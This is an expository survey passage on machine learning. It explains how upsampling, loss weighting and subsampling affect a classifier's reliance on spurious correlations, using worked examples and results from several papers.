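The gradient describes one moment in training. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why a linear classifier would rely on a spurious attribute at the end of training, even when the core features are enough to classify every example.

Their answer uses the *margin* of an example, which is its label times its score. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the direction of the *max-margin classifier*. Of all the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one whose weights have the smallest Euclidean length, or *norm*. It uses a shortcut whenever doing so reduces the total norm.

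A small example shows when this happens. Take 1,000 majority examples and 4 minority examples. Each has a spurious coordinate of $+1$ or $-1$ and a core coordinate of $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ that always has the sign of the label. Each also has its own noise vector with a squared length of 100, at right angles to all the others. There are two simple ways to reach a margin of 1 everywhere:

- With the core feature alone, the weight must be 2, since $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The squared norm is 4.
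- With the shortcut, a weight of 1 on the spurious coordinate gives every majority example a margin of 1 and every minority example a margin of $-1$. The classifier must then add 2 to each minority example through its noise, which costs $2^2/100 = 0.04$ in squared norm. For four examples the total is $1 + 4 \times 0.04 = 1.16$.

The shortcut plus memorisation needs a much smaller squared weight norm. It stays smaller until there are 75 *distinct* minority examples, when $1 + 75 \times 0.04 = 4$. A copy has the same noise as the original, so once the classifier has given the original a margin of 1, the copy has that margin too, without any increase in the norm. Repeating each of the four examples 250 times would fill half of the training set with minority examples and leave the max-margin classifier unchanged.

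The true optimum mixes the two solutions and also uses a little of the majority examples' noise. With four minority examples, its squared norm is 0.83. The table shows how the optimum changes as the number of distinct minority examples grows. In each row, the score of a new minority image is the core feature's contribution minus the attribute's, because the new image's noise matches nothing in training.

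| Distinct minority examples | Contribution of the attribute | Contribution of the core feature | Score of a new minority image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.51 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.29 |
| 75 | 0.42 | 0.46 | +0.04 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.64 | +0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.83 | +0.83 |

The score turns positive at 67 examples, slightly fewer than comparing the two pure solutions would suggest. The attribute's weight reaches zero only when there are as many distinct minority examples as majority examples.

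Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause of failure a *geometric skew*. Let $\|w_{min}\|$ be the smallest norm that fits the minority examples without the spurious attribute, and $\|w_{all}\|$ the smallest norm that fits all the examples without it. In simplified form, their theorem bounds the weight $w_{sp}$ that the max-margin classifier puts on an attribute with values $+1$ and $-1$:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{min}\|}{\|w_{all}\|}} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{all}\|}{\|w_{min}\|} - 1.$$

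The full version adds terms that are small when the attribute is strong or the data are hard to fit. In the example with four minority points, the exact expression in the proof guarantees a weight of at least 0.36, and the actual weight is 0.71.

The theorem assumes a linear classifier and an easy task. In this task, the core features determine the label perfectly, have the same distribution in training and testing, and are independent of the spurious attribute given the label. The spurious attribute has only two values in training and is an input coordinate separate from the core features. These assumptions rule out other reasons for failure, such as a core feature that is too noisy to determine the label.

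The theorem matters in practice only if fitting more examples requires a larger norm. Nagarajan and colleagues found that it does for linear classifiers on 50,000 random features of handwritten digits, and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. In neural networks, the weights also moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit. Nagarajan and colleagues don't prove that this must happen, but suspect it does because larger data sets contain more hard examples.

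They also tested a max-margin linear classifier on data about people's habits and obesity. They chose the training set so that using public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and conflicted with it for 10. The classifier was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the correlation held and 57.2% accurate where it failed. Adding any number of copies of those 10 people to the training set would not change this classifier.

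### What upsampling does repair

Repetition does help with a second problem, which Nagarajan and colleagues call a *statistical skew*. It arises when majority examples appear more often, even if the minority has just as many distinct examples. The max-margin classifier then does not use the spurious attribute, but gradient descent takes extremely long to converge to that classifier.

They solved a case with one core and one spurious coordinate, both $+1$ or $-1$, and a loss of $e^{-\text{margin}}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss. If a fraction $p$ of the examples are majority examples, the weights after training time $t$ are

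$$w_{core} = \tfrac12\left[\ln(1 + 2pt) + \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)\right], \qquad w_{sp} = \tfrac12\left[\ln(1 + 2pt) - \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)\right].$$

For $p = 0.95$, the spurious weight is 24% of the core weight at $t = 1{,}000$ and still 11% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The model learns the correlation in its first steps, when the loss is high, and the later gradients are too small to unlearn it quickly. With $p = 0.5$, the spurious weight is zero throughout. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend oversampling the minority to counter the statistical skew. For the geometric skew, they propose a classifier that requires larger margins on minority examples than on majority ones.

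Their experiments with neural networks isolate the statistical skew by duplicating the *majority*. They made two versions of each of 30,000 digit images, one whose spurious attribute agreed with the label and one whose attribute conflicted with it. One network trained on these 60,000 images. Another trained on the same images plus enough copies from the majority to make it ten times as large as the minority. The second network relied more on the attribute. (They write in their appendix that they duplicated the minority, but this contradicts their definition of the data set.) The experiment shows that unequal shares do harm even when both groups are equally diverse. They did not test the opposite situation, which upsampling creates, where the shares are equal but the diversity is not.

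They ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, with coloured lines as the spurious attribute. The balanced version had neither skew, but the network trained on it was still not completely robust when they changed the lines. They suspect other causes specific to neural networks. However, some of the changed lines had a brightness absent from the training data, so the network's errors don't necessarily mean that it had learned a shortcut.

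### Few copies of many images, or many copies of few

Lee and colleagues separated repetition from diversity more directly. They independently varied the number of distinct minority images available and the share of each batch that these images filled. The larger pool of minority images came from the version of each data set with 5% minority images, and the smaller pool came from the version with 1%. Each batch of 256 images contained either 128 minority images or 2. The table shows average accuracy on unbiased test images over three runs.

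| Pool of minority images | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% version | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| 5% version | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 1% version | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 1% version | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

A large pool of minority examples sampled rarely beat a small pool sampled often on both data sets, by 10.8 points on Colored MNIST and 3.6 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The large pool's result on Colored MNIST varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points, but the gap on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is several times the variation. Lee and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the sampling ratio. They argue that a model that never trains on, say, a scribbled digit in an unusual colour learns the digit's shape incompletely and overfits to the images it has.

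Oversampling the small pool still raised accuracy over leaving it rare, by 17.3 points on Colored MNIST and 9.1 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. On this evidence, an engineer who has only the small pool should oversample it, though collecting more minority images would be better.

A share of 50% is also less than the 90% that full group balancing would give here. At 50%, an image in the usual colour of the digit 3 is still a 3 half of the time, so colour remains a useful clue. Some errors with the small pool may come from this remaining correlation rather than from memorisation. The comparison between pools is still fair because the share is the same for both.

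Lee and colleagues built a method on this result that tries to create diversity from the majority images. One network learns features of the object, another learns features of the bias, and the method swaps the bias features between images. A digit from a majority image can then be paired, in the network's internal features, with the colour of a different digit. On the 1% version of Colored MNIST, accuracy was 74.0% with the two networks alone and 81.7% with swapping. Swapping from the start of training gave only 72.3%, because the networks had not yet separated the two kinds of features and the swaps mostly added noise. On bFFHQ, the data set of young and old faces, swapping later in training raised accuracy from 59.4% to 63.9%.

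### When memorisation removes the need to learn

A spurious correlation alone may not be enough to make a model fail. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested this in an artificial problem much like that of Idrissi and colleagues. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples, and they scaled it up by a factor of five. Without noise coordinates, the model first learned the shortcut. Once it had no majority errors left to correct, it learned the core feature to fit the minority, and it classified new examples from both groups correctly. When each example had its own noise, the model used that noise to fit the minority examples and never went on to learn the core feature. Its training accuracy was perfect in both cases.

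They also proved a version of this for linear classifiers trained with ERM and a very weak penalty on the weights. As the number of examples grows, a classifier without noise to memorise comes to rely on the core feature alone. If there is noise in enough dimensions, and the spurious feature is strong enough compared with it, the classifier almost always predicts the value of the spurious attribute on a new example. The theorem covers only unbalanced training, but it is evidence that memorisation can make a classifier rely on the spurious attribute, and upsampling gives a model more opportunity to memorise because it repeats examples.

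Bayat and colleagues tested this in real networks by estimating how much the prediction for each Waterbirds training image depends on that image being in the training set. A large dependence suggests memorisation, because a network that had learned the bird's shape from other images could classify this one without training on it. After ERM, the dependence was greater for minority images, such as waterbirds on land, than for majority images. Training with group DRO reduced it somewhat for the minority, so putting more emphasis on a small group need not increase memorisation, at least in a well-tuned model.

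In their own remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), two auxiliary networks each train on half of the data and predict the labels of the half they did not train on. MAT adds the logarithms of these predicted probabilities to the main network's scores during training. Suppose an auxiliary network gives a waterbird on land a 90% probability of being a landbird. MAT then adds 2.2 more to the landbird score than to the waterbird score, so the main network needs strong evidence from the bird itself to classify the image correctly. For a waterbird on water, the auxiliary prediction already strongly favours the correct label, so the main network gains little by learning the background as well.

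With group labels only in the validation set, MAT reached worst-group accuracies of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 90.5% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM. Bayat and colleagues did not include upsampling in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether MAT is better than balancing.

In another experiment, they trained a logistic model on 100 points in two dimensions and cut the loss weight of half of one class to a tenth. The model took a different path from ERM but approached the same max-margin classifier. Upsampling has the same expected loss as loss weighting, so in a linear model it would approach that classifier too. Adding a shift to the scores that grew with the norm of the model's weights did change the final classifier. MAT's shift has a fixed size, though, so in a linear model it eventually becomes negligible as the scores grow. In practice, Bayat and colleagues also stop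 training early.

Memorisation can also be harmless. In a regression problem with noisy labels, a model learned the true curve and used details of individual examples only to fit the remaining noise. Its predictions for new inputs stayed close to the curve. When those details were made stronger, the model used them in place of part of the curve, and its predictions got worse. The effect of memorisation therefore depends on whether the model memorises an example before or after it learns the general rule.

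### Repeated backgrounds as new shortcuts

Repeated images can create a new shortcut as well as revive one already in the data. If a class has few images and several happen to show a person standing next to the object, upsampling makes the model train repeatedly on images that pair a person with that class's label.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, studied upsampling on long-tailed data, where a few classes are common and many are rare. They upsampled by class, so their results concern class balancing, not group balancing. On a long-tailed version of MNIST, whose most common class was 100 times as large as the rarest, class balancing raised average accuracy from 65.8% to 90.8% and accuracy on the rarest classes from zero to 77.7%. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of objects, it lowered average accuracy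 from 39.1% to 34.1% and accuracy on the rarest classes from 8.8% to 6.2%.

Their explanation is that the digits have plain backgrounds and the photographs do not. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction seemed to support this. A network trained with class balancing sometimes focused on people in pictures of vehicles, or more on an animal's posture than on its appearance. But the data sets differ in many other ways. On ImageNet-LT, which also consists of photographs, class balancing improved average accuracy from 35.0% to 37.6%.

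To isolate the effect, Shi and colleagues added colour to the long-tailed digits. They gave each image of the five common digits one of ten colours at random, but gave all images of a rare digit the same colour. They also changed a quarter of the labels at random. Class balancing now did worse than ordinary training on both common and rare digits, although it had helped on the uncoloured version.

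Class balancing has a particular disadvantage here because it makes colour a much better predictor of the rare digits, even before any memorisation. Suppose each rare digit has a different colour, and ignore the changed labels. After balancing, a rare digit makes up 10% of the draws, all in its own colour, and the five common digits together add another 5% in that colour. A model that guesses the rare digit from the colour is therefore right two times out of three. Before balancing, if the class sizes shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next, the same guess would be right only about 4% of the time for the rarest digit. Group balancing could not correct this, because the groups it would need, such as rare digits in other colours, contain no images.

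Shi and colleagues also added variety to the repeated images, by cutting backgrounds out of images from common classes and pasting them onto the upsampled images from rare ones. On the most uneven version of CIFAR-100, their method reached 45.8% accuracy, compared with 38.3% for ordinary training in the same experiments. The method also trains a second classifier on the original mix of data, so the new backgrounds may not account for the whole gain.

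### Early stopping and regularisation

The max-margin argument describes the end of training, but engineers can stop earlier. In the example with four minority points, suppose the model's weights start at zero and it trains on group-balanced batches in very small steps. At first, only the weight on the core feature grows. The weight on the attribute starts to grow as the model memorises the four repeated points. It overtakes the weight on the core feature when the model assigns a probability of about 82% to the right label for the repeated points. The model then starts to misclassify new minority images, which it had classified correctly until that point.

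Training accuracy would not show the change, because the model classifies all 1,004 training points correctly from the first step onwards. An engineer would need new minority images to see it. This is a likely reason why Idrissi and colleagues lost so much worst-group accuracy when they chose models by average validation accuracy.

*Regularisation*, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, can have a similar effect. The usual form is an L2 penalty, which adds the squared norm of the weights to the loss. In the same example, the model that minimises the penalised loss classifies new minority images correctly only if $r_{min}$ is more than $0.6\,r_{maj}$. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough that the model fits the repeated points only moderately better than the others.

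A weak L2 penalty may push a model towards the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend L2 regularisation against the statistical skew because it helps the model approach the max-margin classifier faster, but when there are few distinct minority examples, that classifier uses the shortcut. Countering memorisation takes a much stronger penalty. Bayat and colleagues point out that Sagawa and colleagues needed unusually strong L2 regularisation or early stopping to get consistent results from group DRO, and that without them it could revert to behaving like ERM.

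Both remedies are enough when the model can learn the core feature well before it memorises the minority. This is more likely if the network starts with useful features from earlier training, or if the majority images already show the core feature clearly. In Colored MNIST, for example, the 54,751 majority images show plenty of digit shapes, and the minority images are mainly needed to stop colour from predicting the label. The engineer also needs enough minority images in the validation set to notice when accuracy on them starts to fall. With only ten, a single error changes the group's accuracy by ten percentage points, so the choice of stopping point would depend largely on chance.

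Neither remedy can add variety that the training data lack. In the coloured digits of Shi and colleagues, every image of a rare digit has the same colour, so the model cannot learn from those images that the digit also comes in other colours.

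## Upsampling, loss weighting and subsampling compared

Upsampling, loss weighting and subsampling all have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data the choice between them would hardly matter. It does matter when there are only a few dozen minority images, because the methods differ in how noisy the updates are, how often the model trains on each image, and how many distinct images it trains on.

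### The same expected loss, but different training

Suppose a data set has 900 majority and 100 minority examples, with average losses $L_{maj}$ and $L_{min}$. ERM minimises $0.9\,L_{maj} + 0.1\,L_{min}$. Upsampling draws from each group half of the time, so its expected loss is $\frac12 L_{maj} + \frac12 L_{min}$. Loss weighting keeps the 9:1 mix and multiplies majority losses by $\frac59$ and minority losses by 5. This gives the same expected loss, since $0.9 \times \frac59$ and $0.1 \times 5$ both equal $\frac12$. Subsampling discards 800 majority examples and minimises $\frac12 L'_{maj} + \frac12 L_{min}$, where $L'_{maj}$ is the average loss of the 100 that remain. If the data were unlimited, a random subset of a group would have the same average loss as the whole group, and all three methods would minimise the same quantity.

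The table shows how the methods treat individual examples over 1,000 draws.

| Method | Distinct majority examples | Draws of each majority example | Draws of each minority example | Factor on minority losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 900 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upsampling | 900 | 0.56 | 5 | 1 |
| Loss weighting | 900 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Subsampling | 100 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

For the same number of updates, subsampling repeats each minority example just as often as upsampling does. But it also repeats the remaining majority examples equally often, so the model has the same opportunity to memorise both groups. However, $L'_{maj}$ estimates the loss on new majority examples with three times the standard error of an average over all 900. The engineer usually chooses the subset once, before training, so further training doesn't average this error out.

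Upsampling and loss weighting use the same examples but differ in how much the gradient varies from one draw to the next. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, calculated the difference. Let $f_i$ be the share of group $i$ in the data, $a_i$ the share it should have, and $g_i$ its gradient on some weight. The mean squared gradient of a single draw is then

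$$\text{upsampling: } \sum_i a_i\,g_i^2, \qquad \text{loss weighting: } \sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{f_i}\,g_i^2.$$

The variance is the mean square of the gradient minus the square of the average gradient, which is the same for both methods. If all groups have gradients of equal size, the mean square is 2.8 times as large under loss weighting as under upsampling in the two-group example, and 7.3 times as large for the four groups of Waterbirds. Most of the mean square for Waterbirds under loss weighting comes from the 56 waterbirds on land, which are rarely sampled but cause a very large update when they are.

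*Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014) pointed out that weighting a rare class makes its gradients huge, while sampling it more often does not change their size. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) finds that oversampling can have a much smaller variance than weighting, and gives this as the reason it is more stable in practice.

But by the same formula, loss weighting can be less noisy than upsampling. In the example with 900 majority and 100 minority examples, this happens when minority gradients are less than a third as large as majority gradients, as they can be once the model has memorised the minority.

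### Why large weights can make training unstable

An and colleagues show how the extra noise can affect a model with one parameter $\theta$. Group 1 has the loss $\frac12(\theta+1)^2 - \frac12$ when $\theta \le 0$, and group 2 has the loss $\frac12(\theta-1)^2 - \frac12$ when $\theta > 0$. Each loss is zero elsewhere. Group 2 should have the larger share, so the best solution is $\theta = 1$, and $\theta = -1$ is only a local minimum. The model trains on one example at a time with learning rate $\eta$.

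Near $\theta = 1$, only examples from group 2 have a gradient, which equals the distance $d = \theta - 1$. Under upsampling, the next example comes from group 2 with probability $a_2$ and multiplies $d$ by $1-\eta$. An example from group 1 leaves $d$ unchanged. On average, each step therefore multiplies $d^2$ by

$$a_1 + a_2(1-\eta)^2 = 1 - 2\eta a_2 + \eta^2 a_2.$$

The solution is stable if this factor is at most 1, which requires $\eta \le 2$. This condition does not depend on the groups' shares of the original data.

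Under loss weighting, an example from group 2 appears only with probability $f_2$, but its gradient is $a_2/f_2$ times as large. The average factor becomes

$$f_1 + f_2\left(1 - \eta\,\frac{a_2}{f_2}\right)^2 = 1 - 2\eta a_2 + \eta^2\,\frac{a_2^2}{f_2},$$

and stability requires $\eta \le 2f_2/a_2$. The rarer the group, the lower this limit is. In the example of An and colleagues, group 2 makes up 10% of the data but should count for 60%, so the limit is 0.33. For the wrong solution at $\theta=-1$, the same calculation gives a limit of 4.5. With a learning rate between these two values, the model can leave the right solution and settle in the wrong one.

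At $\eta = 0.5$, for instance, each example from group 2 multiplies $d$ by $-2$, so the model moves to the other side of the solution and ends up twice as far away. Five such examples take $\theta$ from 1.1 through 0.8, 1.4, 0.2 and 2.6 to $-2.2$. The common examples of group 1 then move it towards $-1$. Under upsampling, each example from group 2 would halve the distance to the solution.

A lower learning rate prevents these jumps but may not fully solve the problem. An and colleagues also studied small learning rates, using V-shaped losses and an approximation that treats training as gradient descent with random noise. Under loss weighting, the variance of the noise is about 180 times as large around the right solution as around the wrong one. Over a long enough run, the model spends most of its time at the wrong solution, because the noise there rarely dislodges it. In a simulation with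 $\eta=0.12$, the loss-weighted model moved from near $1$ to $-1$, while the upsampled model stayed at $1$.

That result assumes unlimited training, and the move can take a very long time. By the usual estimate, the expected time is proportional to $e^{3.1}$ (about 22) at $\eta = 0.12$ and $e^{37}$ (about $10^{16}$) at $\eta = 0.01$, so an engineer using the lower rate would never see the move.

The argument also assumes batches of one example, and larger batches reduce the noise. Each group's loss is lowest at a different value of $\theta$, whereas a large network can often fit all its training groups at once. Most importantly, every example in a group has the same loss, so there are no individual details to memorise. The argument therefore addresses whether training reaches the minimum of the training loss, but not whether that minimum generalises.

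An and colleagues also compared the methods on real data. One task was to predict which bank customers would take out a deposit; 4,640 did and 36,548 did not. After five passes, upsampling reached an AUC of 0.952, loss weighting 0.931 and ordinary training 0.928. In a regression task on Californian house prices, upsampling's error was 12% to 15% lower than loss weighting's. Neither task had a planted shortcut, so the results support the claim about stability but don't show which method is better against spurious correlations.

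Noise can even be useful if it keeps a model from overfitting its training data. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied language models trained on many languages, some with very little text. They proved that upsampling and loss weighting are equivalent when each update uses the full data set, but not when it uses a random batch. Upsampling then has lower variance and converges faster, but has a higher risk of overfitting. Their remedy, Cooldown, upsamples the rare languages heavily at first and then gradually less.

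### Why the weights lose their effect

A more basic objection to both methods is that they may barely change the final classifier if a network trains long enough to fit all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found this for loss weights in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the network predicted the more heavily weighted class more often on new images. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the weights had no clear relation to its predictions.

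They compared 17 weightings, taking a majority vote over nine runs of each. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image's label. For a single weighting, 78% of the nine runs agreed, so changing the weights made little more difference than changing the random starting point.

The logistic loss explains why. For an example that the model already classifies confidently, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. Multiplying it by a factor $k$ gives

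$$k\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log k)},$$

so the factor has the same effect as a fixed reduction of the margin by $\log k$. For $k = 256$ this is 5.5. While typical margins are around 6, such a shift matters a great deal, but once they reach 60 it is less than a tenth of the total. This is why linear models approach the same max-margin classifier whether or not an engineer weights or repeats some of the examples.

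Byrd and Lipton also removed some of the images of one class and tried to compensate with loss weights, but the network still assigned too many new images to the other class. Subsampling, by contrast, clearly changed the predictions, and Byrd and Lipton suggest it as an alternative when there is enough data.

An L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton regard the L2 result as a problem as much as a solution, because the strength of a penalty meant to control overfitting now also determines how much a minority example counts, and there is no obvious rule for setting that strength.

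However, the effect can take a long time to fade. One of their experiments used BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. Engineers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes, so in an ordinary run the weights would still have affected its predictions.

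Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, responded by analysing mathematically how weights affect the course of training and the accuracy of the final model. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises the later view that, in a finite training run, weights matter through their effect on the margin and through how well they match the training mix to the target mix. The dispute is therefore more about when an engineer stops training than about whether weights have any effect.

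### Larger models can make loss weighting worse

Byrd and Lipton weighted the loss by class, and their experiments had no spurious attribute. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested loss weighting by group on models of increasing size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, a follow-up to the paper that introduced Waterbirds. On CelebA, they trained ResNets with widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network.

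Larger models had higher average accuracy but lower worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the narrowest network reached 74.4% in its worst group, although it misclassified 12.4% of the images in its worst training group. Wide networks that fit every training image scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features reached 73.4%, while models that fit all the training data reached at most 57.6%.

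Subsampling by group reversed the trend. Larger models did better both on average and in the worst group, even though they trained on only 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. A large network trained on the subsampled CelebA set reached 84.9% accuracy in its worst group, about ten points more than the best loss-weighted network. The two networks had nearly the same average accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the reversal by counting how many examples a model would have to memorise. Their artificial data set has 3,000 training examples, 300 of them minority examples, and its core features are much noisier than its spurious ones. The best rule based only on the core features gets about 16% of all examples wrong, or 476, whereas the shortcut of relying on the spurious features gets almost exactly the 300 minority examples wrong. A model that tends to memorise as little as possible will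 therefore use the shortcut.

Upsampling and loss weighting don't change the number of distinct examples each rule gets wrong, because neither method adds or removes a distinct example. After subsampling to 300 majority and 300 minority examples, the shortcut still gets 300 wrong, but the core rule gets only about 95 wrong, so a model that relies on the core feature now has fewer errors left to fit.

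"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" proves that loss weighting can fail in large linear models. When the majority share is at least 2,000 out of 2,001, and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, even with loss weighting. A small model without noise features to memorise misclassifies less than a quarter of its worst group under the same weighting.

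Small models are not necessarily safer. The CelebA networks in this experiment trained without early stopping, and a stronger L2 penalty improved worst-group accuracy in large models. LaBonte and colleagues later compared pretrained models with about 3 million to more than 100 million parameters, and found that larger ones usually had higher worst-group accuracy when the classes were balanced with a suitable method. With an unsuitable method, or none, increasing model size either didn't improve worst-group accuracy or reduced it.

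### Why discarding data can help

The counting argument depends on a noisy core feature. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a second reason, based on the most extreme examples in each group.

Their simplest case has unequal classes and a single input coordinate. Suppose the majority class has 10,000 examples centred on $-3.5$ and the minority class has 100 centred on $+3.5$, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The fairest boundary is at zero. But the max-margin classifier puts its boundary midway between the largest majority example and the smallest minority example. Among 10,000 draws, the most extreme is typically 3.85 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 2.51 among 100 draws. The boundary therefore ends up at

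$$\tfrac12\left[(-3.5 + 3.85) + (3.5 - 2.51)\right] = 0.67.$$

This boundary is too close to the minority class, and about 0.23% of new minority examples fall on the wrong side. If the engineer keeps only 100 majority examples, the most extreme examples of each class are about equally far out, and the boundary is near zero. At exactly zero, the error would be 0.02%, about a tenth as large.

Unequal group sizes tilt the boundary instead of shifting it. With enough majority examples, their extremes lie so close to the boundary that minority examples no longer affect its position. The classifier then approaches the one it would have learned from the majority groups alone. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that this happens when the majority's extremes extend further than the minority's by a distance that depends on the strength of the spurious feature. They also proved that subsampling has a lower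 worst-group error in that case.

None of this happens if the distribution has a fixed end point. For uniformly distributed examples, the largest of 100 draws is already close to the end and another 9,900 draws barely increase it, so subsampling makes no real difference. The abstract's term for the harmful case, "heavy tails", is a little misleading, because the theorems apply to normal distributions, whose tails statisticians call light. The harm depends on the most extreme example moving outwards as the sample grows.

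Chaudhuri and colleagues compare subsampling with ERM, not with upsampling. But their ERM classifier is the max-margin classifier, so repeating the minority examples would not improve it.

In a test of the idea on the features of trained networks, fitting a new final layer to subsampled data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were about as large with the features reduced to four dimensions, which is closer to the setting of the theory. But the test didn't include upsampling on the same features, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from discarding data and how much from giving the groups equal shares of the data.

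Group subsampling discards data, which can leave too little to learn from. On Waterbirds it leaves 224 images, while even ResNet-18, a fairly small network by current standards, has 11.2 million parameters, or 50,000 per image. The network could memorise all the images without learning what a waterbird looks like. Because it can memorise every group equally well, this wouldn't make it rely on the background in particular, but it could still do badly on all four groups. Pretraining reduces the risk, since a network that already has useful features needs fewer images to learn the task.

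### Class balancing over long training runs

LaBonte and colleagues compared all three methods without the careful tuning that often hides the differences between them. They balanced only by class, so the spurious correlation within each class remained, and they did not test group-balanced batches. They used two pretrained networks, ConvNeXt-V2 Base (88 million parameters) for the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT Base for CivilComments. They left MultiNLI out of this comparison because its classes are already equal in size.

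LaBonte and colleagues trained each network without early stopping until it fit the training data very closely. This took 100 passes through Waterbirds and 20 through each of the other two data sets, which for CelebA is about three times as many updates as usual. They repeated each run with three random seeds and tracked worst-group accuracy throughout.

On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under upsampling and loss weighting was good early in training but then collapsed, ending no better than under training without class balancing (ERM). Subsampling did not collapse, and on CelebA it was the best method, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. Class-balanced upsampling therefore did worse than subsampling and worse than the same run stopped earlier, but not clearly worse than ERM.

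LaBonte and colleagues believe the models overfit the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA. The table shows how many times a model trains on each example over a whole run with upsampling by class.

| Data set | Each example in the smaller class | Each example in the larger class | Ratio | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 215 | 65 | 3.3 | no |
| CelebA | 67 | 12 | 5.7 | yes |
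| CivilComments | 88 | 11 | 7.8 | yes |

The number of repeats alone can't explain the pattern, because it is highest on Waterbirds, where upsampling did not collapse. The ratio between the classes fits better, though three data sets are too few to be sure. The collapse also looks like what Byrd and Lipton described, since both methods gradually lost their advantage over unbalanced training. Overfitting and the weights losing their effect may well be the same process, since memorised examples barely affect the updates.

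Subsampling did badly on Waterbirds. Waterbirds are the smaller class, with 1,113 images, so balancing the classes means discarding more than two thirds of the landbirds. Only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water remain. CelebA doesn't have this problem because its only small group, blond men, is in the smaller class, which subsampling keeps in full.

LaBonte and colleagues attribute the harm to the drop in landbirds on water from 3.8% of the data to 2.5%. But upsampling by class did much better, even though it also reduces this group to 2.5% of each batch. The more likely cause is that subsampling discards 128 of the group's 184 distinct images, while upsampling keeps them all. LaBonte and colleagues advise caution with class subsampling whenever the larger class contains a small minority group, but an engineer can follow this advice only if they know the group exists.

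They also propose a compromise called *mixture balancing*, which discards examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2:1, and then upsamples the smaller class to fill half of each batch. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 ratio keeps about 111 landbirds on water, twice as many as full subsampling keeps. The model trains on each waterbird twice as often as on each remaining landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often with upsampling alone.

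| Data set | Best method by worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | mixture balancing, 2:1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | subsampling | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | mixture balancing, 3:1 | 77.6% |

On Waterbirds, upsampling reached 79.9%, so mixture balancing improved on it only slightly. On CelebA, mixture balancing lessened the collapse but did not match subsampling. Upsampling less, without discarding any data, did worse than mixture balancing because it left the classes unequal in each batch.

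LaBonte and colleagues chose the ratio using validation data with group labels, but choosing it by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no group labels, gave the same ratio on all three data sets. The methods ranked similarly with two other families of image networks, Swin Transformer and ResNet, although the accuracies differed.

These findings seem to contradict Idrissi and colleagues, who got good results from upsampling on the same data sets and advised against subsampling by class. But they used group labels to tune their settings extensively, including when to stop training. LaBonte and colleagues agree that well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent the collapse. An engineer without group labels for validation can't tune early stopping this way, and so risks the collapse.

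### Choosing which examples to keep

The methods so far discard examples at random. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, instead choose which examples to discard, without using group labels. They first train a network to learn mainly the shortcut, by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples it already fits well. Examples on which this network has a high loss are probably from the minority.

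They then train a second network, using the first one's predictions to steer it towards the core feature, much as Bayat and colleagues do with their method, MAT. They measure how hard the core feature is to recognise in each example by the second network's average loss on that example during training.

The final set contains the probable minority examples, up to the size limit, plus some majority examples. If the set is small, Fazla and Hashemi choose majority examples that range from easy to hard, because easy ones alone would vary too little. If it is larger, they keep the easiest majority examples and drop those with an easy shortcut but a difficult core feature. They then train an ordinary classifier with class weights on the selected set.

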